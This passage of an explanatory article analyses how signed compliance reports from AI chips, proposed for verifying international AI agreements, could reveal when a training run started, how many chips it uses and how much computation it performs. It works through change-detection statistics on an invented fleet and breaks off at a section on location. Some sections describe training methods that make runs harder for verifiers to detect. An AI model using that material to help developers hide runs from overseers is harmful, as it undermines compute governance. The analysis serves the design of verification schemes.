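# Inferring the size, timing and site of AI training runs from the compliance reports of many chips

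## Chip compliance reports and what they could give away

A chip compliance report is a short, digitally signed message that carries the verdict of a check on an AI chip, which is a pass if the chip follows an agreed rule and a fail if it does not. Researchers have proposed such reports as a way for rival states to confirm that neither is breaking an agreement on AI, while each keeps its models, data and code private. The fleet is all the chips that a reporting scheme covers.

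An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer. A training run is the job that produces an AI model. The chips repeatedly compare the model's predictions with a huge body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's numerical parameters. One chip would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers spread the run over many chips that constantly exchange results. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take large-scale use to mean thousands of AI chips for several months.

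A single compliance report shows that one chip passed one check. It also shows when the chip sent the report, which key signed it and which route it took across the network. Together, the reports from a large fleet could reveal the size of a training run. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chips that each report once an hour, and in an ordinary hour 1% of them, or 1,000 chips, change status (a start, a stop, a gap in the reports, a new key or a different verdict) for reasons unrelated to any large job. If a developer starts a training run on 16,000 of the chips and the start shows up in the reports, nearly 17,000 chips change status that hour. The excess over the usual 1,000 is close to the size of the run.

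That calculation uses assumed numbers. Nobody appears to have published a test of the inference on real compliance reports, which is unsurprising because most of the proposals have not been implemented.

### Attestation

The technical name for a signed hardware report is attestation, which Nvidia defines as "cryptographically verifying claims about hardware and software to establish trust between parties". The chip creates a digital signature using a secret number, its private key, and the maker vouches for a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message was signed with the private key and that not even one character has changed since.

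On Nvidia's recent GPUs, a program on the server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, which Nvidia calls evidence. The GPU signs the evidence with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia. The program then sends the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

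A pass means that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. It does not cover the GPU's workload, so a GPU would pass while training a model that a treaty forbids. An agreement between states would need a verdict on the workload, or at least on the chip's location. Both sides would also have to trust the signer, and a Chinese ministry has little reason to rely on a verdict from an American company's server about keys the same company certified. The verdict is also only reliable if the chip's private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake the chip's location.

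### Prover, verifier and the flexHEG proposal

The prover is the state or company whose chips are checked, and the verifier receives the reports and judges compliance. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how the US and Chinese governments would check each other under a bilateral agreement. Each would be the prover for its own chips and the verifier for the other's. Inside one country, the prover might be an AI company and the verifier a regulator.

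An observer is anyone who reads the reports to learn more than whether the chips comply. The verifier is a more obvious candidate than an eavesdropper on the network, though either could be one. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence activities among their six layers of verification, so under their plan the state that receives the reports would also have its intelligence agencies working on verification.

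Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write that, ideally, a neutral inspector would look at everything and pass on only the finding. They think it extremely difficult to find an inspector whom all the major powers would trust, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes hardware to do the job. Their design, flexHEG, seals each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can access all the data and instructions that go in and out, check them against a rule, and sign the result. The design would be open source so that every party could audit it.

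If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the private key. The circuit could also blow fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could block any chip that misses a regular firmware update, such as one every three months. Guarantee processors can also authenticate one another and pool their findings, so that they output only a claim about the whole run, such as that it used fewer than a set number of operations.

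All this is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that, if someone took on the work, engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues, discussing verification technologies in general, say many have not been stress-tested or do not even exist yet.

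### What chips report today

The closest system in use to chip compliance reporting is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a commercial service for monitoring fleets of its GPUs. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional service, and it was generally available under that name by May 2026. A small program on each server streams readings of power, temperature, utilisation, errors and the state of the links between chips to Nvidia's cloud. The service also runs the attestation check daily or on demand. Operators can view utilisation across their whole fleet or by zone, which Nvidia says can be a group of machines at one physical location.

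Anyone with access to those readings doesn't need to infer a run from verdicts. If several thousand GPUs at one site go from idle to full load in the same hour, the utilisation graph shows it. Compliance reports withhold these readings, so the question is how much of the same information an observer could recover from the timing and number of the messages.

Nvidia can also estimate where a GPU is. PC Guide's *nvidia can now track the location of ai gpus*, citing Reuters, reports that the service uses the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers and is about as precise as locating a device by its internet address. Researchers have proposed a stricter version of the method to combat smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place sends a signal, the chip replies with its signed identity, and the response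 time limits how far away the chip can be.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence, until then purely voluntary, would become mandatory for non-American "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. The requirement is meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about the size of the invented fleet above, though Nvidia's figure includes GPUs from more than one owner. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for refusing. The stated purpose is narrow, but the tool, as Nvidia described it in May, collects much more than identity and location.

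No law or treaty in force in early December 2026 appears to require AI chips to send compliance reports. The closest candidate is the Chip Security Act, a US bill of May 2025 against chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which also notes that the text does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's wording in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, under which exported chips must carry a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment and periodic on-site audits count as one. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chip as acceptable means. The bill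 could therefore become law without any chip having to send a report.

By 11 November the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress had still not settled the matter on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

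A proposal for next year would be much closer to the schemes the researchers have in mind. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that he will seek to require licences for operating advanced processors, and Infobae reports that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Every covered chip would then send a stream of messages, whatever the drafters intended to learn from them.

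### Start date, size and site

Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorised access and above all from theft. A reporting scheme could fully meet that standard and still reveal when a run began, how many chips it uses and where they are. These facts would not help a thief copy the model, but a military or a company has other reasons to guard them.

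The size of a run is the most informative detail, because it can be used to estimate the run's total computation and cost. In the invented fleet, 16,000 chips working for 90 days use about 34.6 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second, the run uses about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Governments already use such totals as a rough proxy for how risky a model may be, and a rival could use them to guess how capable the next model will be. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $69 million, a figure that would interest competitors and investors.

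Large runs last months, so a rival who knows a run's start date and size can estimate when it will end and prepare a response. A company would lose the surprise of a product launch. A defence ministry would lose more, because a foreign analyst could learn something about its plans and troubles from a run that begins weeks after a crisis or breaks off early.

The site of a training run matters to anyone who might want to interfere with it. Petrie and colleagues warn that if one state seems about to pull far ahead in a race, its rivals could resort to destabilising military action, and a state considering that would want to know which building to hit. Saboteurs and spies would need the location too. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, so the secret is usually which one holds the run, and in which months.

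### Declared runs and promises to reveal only compliance

Whether the verifier would learn anything new depends on what the agreement already makes the prover disclose, and some proposals require a lot. In Baker and colleagues' framework, the prover declares its large-scale uses of AI chips, and the verifier confirms that these follow the rules and then that no undeclared ones exist. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, lets the verifier test that registry, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. A verifier with such a registry has little need to estimate the size of a run from the pattern of reports.

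Domestic law has moved in the same direction. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The hypothetical run would have exceeded both thresholds.

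Petrie and colleagues argue that verification through extensive transparency could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between rivals. They offer flexHEG as a way to prove that a run stayed under a limit without disclosing its exact total. A pattern of reports that reveals the run's size to the verifier would defeat that purpose.

The two positions are closer than they look. Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported, "preferably via confidentiality-preserving technologies", so a prover might give its registry to a sealed machine rather than to a rival's officials. Scher and Thiergart likewise note that chips that attest their own location might reveal only the general area. Even if a prover declares everything to the verifier, it may still need to protect that information from third countries and network operators, who are not entitled to it.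 The declaration may also give only a quarterly total, while hourly reports would reveal timing to the hour.

The pattern can also help the verifier do its job. If 16,000 chips change status together and the prover has declared no run, the verifier has good reason to ask why. A prover who objects to the inference in general is therefore partly objecting to the detection of undeclared runs.

### Secrecy by compilation

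Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classifying national security information, allows US officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items. Under section 1.7(e), the items together must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal.

Compliance reports fit this description closely. A report that one chip passed its check at three o'clock is not secret, but many reports together can show that 16,000 particular chips stopped reporting and resumed in the same hour, an association that no single report contains. If the training run is part of a military programme, that association could well meet the order's standards, which cover military plans and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of installations that matter to national security.

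The order governs only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it would not protect a private company's run or a Chinese one. But it shows what an American official would have to consider before agreeing to let government chips report to a foreign verifier. The official would have to judge the whole stream of reports, over months and across every chip, and not just the format of a single report. Besides the prover, only the verifier would have a complete copy of that stream.

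## Why the chips of one training run change status together

Developers train most large AI models synchronously, meaning that every chip in the run works on the same step at the same time and waits for the others to finish before moving on. Thousands of chips can therefore start, stop and restart as a group.

One chip cannot hold a large model, so the developer divides the chips into groups that each hold a complete copy. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an arrangement that works out at 128 groups of 128. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on keeping very large runs going despite failures, sets out the same basic scheme. Each step goes as follows:

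1. Each group runs its copy of the model on a different share of the training data.
2. The group computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and add them up.
4. Every chip applies the total to its part of the model. The copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

The third stage needs a gradient from every group, so a slow chip delays the rest and a failed chip stops them. Meta's engineers found that one slow GPU could hold up thousands of others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that after a failure, all the chips normally go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. They must also reconnect to one another, because the usual communication software fixes the list of participants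 when it starts. Reconnecting took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.

A power meter can detect individual training steps. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power draw of an Nvidia H100 falls by 80% within milliseconds when the chips pause to exchange data. Hourly compliance reports are far too infrequent to show steps, which took about 20 seconds on average in Salpekar and colleagues' very large run. The reports could only show events that change a chip's next report, such as a new key, or that prevent the chip from reporting on time.

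### From allocation to shutdown

The flexHEG design shows how the start of a training run could show up in the chips' compliance reports. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch a way to count the operations used to produce a model. When a job begins, the operator switches each chip off and on again to erase its memory. The flexHEG hardware beside the chip generates a new session identifier, which labels this period of work, and resets the chip's operation count to zero. Each guarantee processor also creates a session key to encrypt the data its chip sends, and shares the key with the chips that need to read that data.

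If 16,000 chips join a run, they get new identifiers and keys at about the same time. An hourly report that includes the identifiers or the keys would reveal when the run started, even though every chip still passes.

In one version of the design, each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside governance body before sending data to the others. That body would receive a list of the run's chips, so it would not have to infer the run from compliance reports. Petrie and Aarne think this could be a useful level of transparency for international coordination. In their alternative, each device stores a table of keys, so no request is needed.

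The table below lists the stages of a training run in order. A workload class is the type of job that a guarantee processor recognises, such as training or inference (running a finished model). The right-hand column is inferred from the proposals and from how operators manage runs.

| Event | What could change in the reports |
|---|---|
| Allocation of chips to the run | Fresh attestations, if the operator checks the chips before use |
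| Start | New session identifiers and keys, counters at zero, a new workload class |
| Saved checkpoint | Usually nothing, or a new verdict if the scheme checks the run at each save |
| Failure and restart | A few minutes of silence, then perhaps new identifiers and keys |
| Replacement of a failed server | A handful of chips leave and spares join |
| Resizing | A block of chips joins or leaves |
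| Licence renewal | A new licence, possibly on every chip at once |
| Usage limit reached | A fail, or a halt, on every chip at once |
| End | An idle workload class, then new keys as the chips move to other jobs |

A usage limit could make all the chips in a run change status almost at once. In the flexHEG counting scheme, each chip keeps a log of the operations done by every chip whose work could have influenced its own data, and sends that log with any data it passes on. After each exchange of gradients, the chips therefore hold almost the same total. If an agreement capped runs at 10^26 operations, the invented run would reach the cap after about 72 days, and all its chips would cross it within a step or so of one another.

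The log also weakens secrecy because it contains one entry per chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest attaching a signed certificate with the detailed log to any data that leaves the run, so that an auditor can combine several pieces of work without double counting. Anyone who received that certificate could count the entries to find the size of the run.

Petrie and Aarne describe chips that need a new licence from time to time to keep working. Either a secure clock or a count of the chip's cycles determines when each licence expires. If the chips use a clock, renewals follow the calendar whatever the chips are doing. If they use a cycle count, busy chips use up their licences faster than idle ones, and chips that have worked in lockstep since the same renewal run out together.

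*Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) describes sharp drops in power when GPUs stop computing to save the model, but this pause changes no key or counter. Checkpoints would affect the chips' status only if a scheme ran its checks whenever the run saved the model's parameters, which Petrie and Aarne mention as a possibility. Salpekar and colleagues save every 100 steps, so under such a scheme their run would produce a batch of new verdicts roughly every half hour.

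Runs also change size. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small-scale warm-up, training at full scale, and a later stage in which the developer adds machines and the model learns to handle longer texts. Each addition would look like the start of a small run. When a run ends, its machines stop at almost the same time, according to *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026).

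### How often runs stop

If restarts show up in the reports, an observer can detect the run at many points besides its start and end. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unplanned, and Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate, the hypothetical 16,000-chip run would be interrupted nearly 780 times in 90 days.

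Hardware has since become more reliable, but runs have grown. Salpekar and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is down from nearly four unplanned interruptions for Llama 3, but the larger job still stopped about every 2.6 hours.

The paper gives one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. If each recovery took ten minutes, only 44% of the time would go to useful training. The 18-minute figure deserves some caution, because the paper calls it an estimate in one place and production data in another. It also implies a failure rate nearly three times the rate expected from the 32,000-GPU job if failures grew in proportion to the number of servers.

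Other sources also suggest that interruptions are frequent, though. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first job failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour during a real run, but does not give the run's chip count there.

People also stop runs. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because engineers kept changing the training method. Across 778,135 jobs at ByteDance over three months, manual restarts to change code or data made up 17.3% of incidents.

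How visible a restart would be in hourly reports depends on what it changes. If the chips go silent for ten minutes, and each chip reports at its own random minute of the hour, about one chip in six would miss its report, or roughly 2,700 of the 16,000. If the guarantee processors kept reporting through the crash, no chip would miss a report. A new session identifier would be much more visible, because it would still be in place when each chip in the run next reported.

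The designers of a reporting scheme would have to decide whether a restart from a checkpoint counts as a new job. ByteDance's system leaves the software environment in place on healthy machines and replaces only the faulty ones. A scheme that worked the same way might change the keys of the chips in the replacement machines and of the few chips that exchange data with them.

### Training methods that weaken the pattern

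The methods developers use to avoid losing thousands of chips to one fault also make runs harder to spot. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 GPUs in four buildings into 12 replicas of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model. When they deliberately stopped one replica, the others stalled for about three minutes and then continued training without it. An observer would see 8,192 chips restart, a twelfth of the run. This was a single short experiment, and the replicas all started together, so a report that recorded the start would still cover the whole run.

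Google splits Gemini 2.5's training run across groups of its own AI chips, called slices. When hardware fails, training continues on the remaining slices at about 97% of full speed, which suggests that only a few percent of the chips drop out. Spare machines make the visible change even smaller. ByteDance keeps enough of them ready to cover nearly all simultaneous failures, so a typical fault replaces one server with another, and the rest of the run resumes on the same machines.

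*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a training method that couples the chips in a run more loosely. The chips form separate groups, called "learners", and communication between learners needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary synchronous training. If a learner fails, the others carry on, and it can rejoin later with out-of-date parameters. In tests with simulated failures, a model with 5 billion parameters performed as well as one trained the ordinary way. The researchers also tried adding spare chips from scattered locations, and a run assembled like that need not have a single start to detect. But these models have far fewer parameters than the several trillion in Salpekar and colleagues' test, so it is unclear how well the method would hide a leading developer's run.

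Distance alone does not stop the chips of one training run from changing status together. Google trained the largest model in its first Gemini family across several data centres, according to *Gemini* (2023). If chips at several sites work in step, their reports change together, and the observer learns that the sites belong to one run.

Power smoothing could also disguise a training run, but only where a scheme judges the workload by power, because smoothing doesn't change identifiers or keys. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives GPUs filler work during pauses, which removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw. A scheme that judges workloads by power is conceivable, since Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements.

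### Other reasons for chips to change together

Unrelated changes also come in bursts, which the invented fleet's steady background rate of 1% an hour leaves out. During the Llama 3 run, automated maintenance such as firmware and operating-system upgrades interrupted training at least once a day. Other causes listed in *TrainMover* (2024) include urgent security patches, power and cooling plans, and the reassignment of servers in shared clusters.

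Power faults can affect far more equipment. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes how about 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid within seconds in July 2024. If a disturbance like that also cut power to AI chips, their reports would stop together whether or not they were training anything. On a smaller scale, a failed network switch would stop the reports of every chip that sends them through it.

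The compliance scheme would itself cause bursts of status changes. If firmware updates are compulsory, operators who wait for the deadline will update much of the fleet in the same few days. A change to the agreed rules would have a similar effect.

These changes tend to affect chips that share a building, a switch or a firmware version, while a run's changes affect the chips assigned to its job. This distinction stops helping when one run fills a whole building. Operators also combine the two kinds of event. ByteDance, for example, delays non-urgent software changes until the next failure, typically for up to 24 hours, and then restarts the job with the new version.

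### The condition for a leak

An observer learns nothing about a run from reports that do not depend on the work the chips are doing. Let *W* be the assignment of work to chips, and let *R* be everything the observer receives, including the verdicts, times, keys, routes and gaps. There is no leak if the probability of *R* given *W* is the same for every *W* that complies with the rules. Collecting more reports would then not help the observer, because the whole collection would be equally likely under every compliant assignment. The condition excludes breaches because the scheme exists to reveal them.

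As with classification by compilation, the condition applies to all the reports together. Suppose every chip changes its key once a day at an hour that looks random. Taken alone, a training chip's record would then be indistinguishable from an idle chip's. But if all the chips in a run change keys when the job restarts, they do so at the same hour, and comparing their records reveals the run.

A scheme could come close to meeting the condition. Each guarantee processor would send a pass on a fixed hourly schedule, under a key that never changes, whether its chip was training, idle or broken. Licences would expire on fixed dates. If the prover followed the rules, the stream of passes would be the same every month.

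The hardware makes this difficult. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to turn into a guarantee processor, but a card that shares the server's power supply stops reporting whenever the server loses power, including when the operator switches the chips off and on for a new job. To keep reporting, the card would need a separate power supply and its own connection to the verifier.

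Mistaken verdicts would also break the condition. Petrie and Aarne warn that software that classifies jobs by their general patterns could flag innocent ones. If 16,000 chips were running the same program, they could easily trigger the same false alarm in the same hour.

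## Working out a run's start, size and site from the reports

Suppose a reporting scheme fails the no-leak condition because each chip in a run shows a status change in its next report whenever the run starts or restarts. An observer who keeps all the reports can then work out when the run began, how many and which chips it uses and, with some information from the network, where those chips are.

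*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests a benefit of locating chips remotely: regulators might spot a large active cluster in one region and make a "ballpark estimate" of the size of the model in training. The paper does not explain how to make the estimate. The calculations below illustrate how, using assumed inputs for an invented fleet of 100,000 chips and a training run that uses 16,000 of them.

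### When the run started

In an ordinary hour, each of the 100,000 chips has a 1% chance of changing status. If the chips change independently, the hourly number of changes averages 1,000, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. In the hour when the run starts, all 16,000 of its chips change, and so do about 840 of the other 84,000. The total of 16,840 is about 500 standard deviations above the average.

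An observer who raises an alarm at five standard deviations above the average would also notice a much smaller run, of about 160 chips, and would have a false alarm roughly once in two centuries.

Real chips don't fail independently. The chips in a rack share power and cooling, so they all go down together if the rack loses either. Nvidia's NVL72 racks hold 72 GPUs each. If every background change hit a whole rack of that size, the fleet would behave like 1,389 racks instead of 100,000 chips. The average would stay at 1,000 changes an hour, but the standard deviation would rise to about 267. The start of the 16,000-chip run would still stand out by 59 standard deviations, but the smallest run that reaches five standard deviations would grow to about 1,350 chips. False alarms would also be more common, about one every ten to fifteen years, because a count of some 14 racks an hour produces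 extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts. A real fleet would have a mixture of single faults and larger ones, so its threshold probably lies between 160 and 1,350 chips, or higher if whole buildings often drop out.

The precision of the start time depends on when the chips report. If they all report on the hour, the observer learns only the hour in which the run started. But a scheme's designers may well spread the reports over the hour to avoid congestion. This helps the observer, because the rate of status changes then rises from about one every 3.6 seconds to nearly five a second when the run starts.

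Statisticians call the task of detecting such a shift quickly "quickest change detection", and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) surveys methods for doing it with many streams of data at once. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CuSum, procedure, which came out of factory quality control. The observer keeps a running score. For each new observation, the observer divides its probability if the change has happened by its probability if nothing has happened, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. The score never falls below zero, and the observer declares a change when it passes a threshold.

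A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is about

(ln *γ*) / *I*

where *γ* is the average time between false alarms and *I* is the average amount that the score gains per unit of time once the change has happened. CuSum achieves this delay. In the invented fleet with independent chips, *I* is about 8.8 per second. If the observer accepts one false alarm a century, *γ* is about 3.2 billion seconds, ln *γ* is about 22, and the delay is two and a half seconds. Faults that hit whole racks would lengthen it. The time that the chips take to connect to one another would blur the start by more than that, so an observer might reasonably hope to date a run to within a minute or so.

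The formula assumes the observer knows what the fleet looks like after the change, which would require knowing the size of the run. The usual remedy, which Halme and Koivunen describe, is to keep several scores in parallel, each for a different assumption, and act on the first to pass its threshold.

*Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) addresses almost exactly the observer's problem, though not for AI chips. It considers many independent streams, an unknown subset of which change at the same unknown moment. The method computes a CuSum score for each stream and adds up the scores. For a given threshold, the detection delay is roughly inversely proportional to the total information in the affected streams, so if twice as many chips join a run, the observer notices it in about half the time. The paper tests a version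 of the method on data from internet-connected devices that a botnet had taken over. *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection* (Wang and Samworth, 2016) also pools data across series to find changes too small to see in any single one.

Their mathematics also applies to chips, but their evidence doesn't show how regular a real fleet's background activity is. A firmware deadline could produce a burst of changes as large as the start of a run. The observer would need some months of history to learn the fleet's usual patterns, and even then it would be better to wait and see whether the same chips change together again.

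### How many chips it uses

If *C* chips change status in the hour a run starts, the run's estimated size is (*C* − 1,000) / 0.99 chips. The 1,000 is the number of changes expected without the run, and dividing by 0.99 corrects for the 1% of the run's chips that would have changed anyway. For 16,840 changes, the estimate is 16,000 chips. The random error is about 29 chips if the background changes are independent, and about 250 chips, or 1.5% of the run, if they occur in whole racks of 72.

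An error in the background rate has little effect on the estimate. If the true rate that hour was 1.5%, the observer's estimate would be about 16,400. The estimate is far off only when another large event falls in the same hour or part of the run doesn't appear in the reports.

The second problem is likely to be common. In the earlier example, where a restart shows up only as ten minutes of silence, about one chip in six misses its report, so the observer would estimate the run at a sixth of its true size.

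Two restarts would be enough to correct the error. Suppose each silence reveals a random sixth of the run's chips. The observer gets a list of about 2,667 chips from each restart, and about 444 chips appear on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 16,000 chips, with a typical error of 4%. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

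This only works if each chip's reporting minute varies from hour to hour. If each chip keeps its own fixed minute, two restarts at the same point in the hour catch the same chips, two at different points may catch none in common, and the formula fails. The observer would then have to collect lists from many restarts until no new chips appeared.

### Which chips belong to it

After the start, the observer has a list of 16,840 chips that changed status, about 5% of which are not part of the run. Restarts shorten the list. A chip outside the run has a 1% chance of changing status in any given hour, so it matches *k* of the run's joint changes by chance with probability 0.01^*k*. Of the 84,000 chips outside the run, about 840 match the first change, about 8 match the first two, and the expected number that match the first three is 0.08. If the run stopped as often as Meta's Llama 3 run did, the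 third joint change would come within about six hours of the start.

This needs little computing power. The observer only has to take the lists from the hours with unusually many changes and keep the chips that recur, rather than compare every chip's history with every other's, which would require about five billion comparisons.

Rack-wide faults don't change the average number of chips wrongly counted as members, but they make these errors come in groups. After two joint changes, the observer would have about a one-in-nine chance of wrongly including a whole rack of 72 chips, and would otherwise include almost no outside chips. A chip outside the run is harder to exclude if it shares a fault with the run, for example because it is working on another customer's job that depends on the same unreliable network switch. Its changes would repeatedly match the run's, and because the calculation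 treats each coincidence as independent, it would wrongly count the chip as a member. This would make the size estimate slightly too high, but the observer would still identify the right building.

If restarts show only as gaps in the reports, requiring a chip to match every change would exclude nearly all of the run's chips, so the observer would have to count matches instead. Over 80 restarts, or about nine days, a chip in the run that misses its report at one restart in six would show about 13 matching gaps. A chip outside the run would average less than one. If the observer accepted every chip with at least five, the list would omit about 25 of the run's 16,000 chips and include about 110 from outside the run.

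Halme and Koivunen discuss how to control such errors when judging many streams separately. The usual measure is the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of detections that are wrong. It suits a long list of chips better than the chance of making even one mistake. In the example, the rate is 5% after one joint change and 0.05% after two.

Detecting small runs requires a more sensitive method. Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection*, test each stream separately and sort the results from most to least surprising. They then find the point in the list where the number of surprising results exceeds what chance would produce by the widest margin. If the margin is large enough, they declare a change and flag every stream up to that point as possibly affected. Their theory covers changes that affect fewer than about √*N* of *N* streams,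 or about 316 chips in the invented fleet. A run of 16,000 chips is about fifty times larger, so the observer wouldn't need this method for a run close in size to a leading developer's.

The observer can also analyze stored reports later. *Likelihood Scores for Sparse Signal and Change-Point Detection* (2021) aims to find both the moments of change in previously collected data and the sequences affected. An intelligence agency that stored two years of compliance reports could go back and pick out runs it had no reason to look for at the time.

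### How much computation it performs

The reports give the number of chips and the length of the run. To get the total number of operations, the observer multiplies these by the peak speed of each chip and by the utilisation rate, following the formula in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). The utilisation rate here is the share of peak speed that goes into the calculations the model requires. The rest is lost to waiting for memory and for other chips.

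The peak speed depends on the type of chip. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 and 312 trillion for its predecessor, the A100. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% utilisation for the training of Llama 3.1 on H100s. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 16,000 of them perform about 5 × 10^25 over 90 days.

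That is less than half of the 1.2 × 10^26 given earlier for the same run, which was based on an assumed speed of a quadrillion operations a second per chip. An H100 could reach that speed only at its peak, though a newer chip with a peak of 2.5 quadrillion would sustain it at 40% utilisation. The difference could matter legally, because both totals are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only the larger is above the 10^26 in the revoked American order. For scale, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, put the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 operations in a summary with data to late 2025.

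The total is a product, so an error in any factor changes it by the same proportion. The table starts from the estimate of 5 × 10^25 and changes one input at a time.

| What the observer gets wrong | True total |
|---|---|
| The number of chips, by 250 | Within 1.6% of the estimate |
| The start and end, by an hour each | Within 0.1% |
| Utilisation is 30% or 50%, not 40% | 3.7 or 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation is 21% | 2.6 × 10^25 |
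| The chips are A100s, not H100s | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| The run lasts nine months, not 90 days | 1.5 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% typical of large runs. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports the 21% average for a real run, and only about 8% for one of its later phases. A whole run of H100s at that phase's efficiency would fall just under the EU threshold. But EngGPT2's total was 5.7 × 10^22 operations, nearly 900 times smaller than the invented run, and a developer spending tens of millions of dollars on chips has more reason to keep them busy.

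Small independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If utilisation is uncertain by a quarter and the number of chips by 1.5%, the total number of operations is uncertain by a quarter, and a better chip count would hardly improve the estimate. The reports therefore give an accurate figure for chip-hours and a rough one for operations. A rival could narrow the estimate of operations considerably with a spy in the engineering team or a published paper on the developer's previous model.

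While the run continues, its length is the larger unknown. Epoch AI estimates that the time leading developers spend training a model has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. An observer on day 90 could treat nine months as a rough upper limit on the run's total length.

The same arithmetic shows how well a verifier could detect undeclared runs from the reports. To perform 10^25 operations in 90 days, a developer needs about 3,200 H100s, more than twice the 1,350 that would stand out in a single hour even with rack-wide faults. Over nine months, the developer would need only about 1,070, which is too few to stand out in a single hour. The run's restarts would still reveal it, because the same thousand chips would change together each time.

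### Where it is

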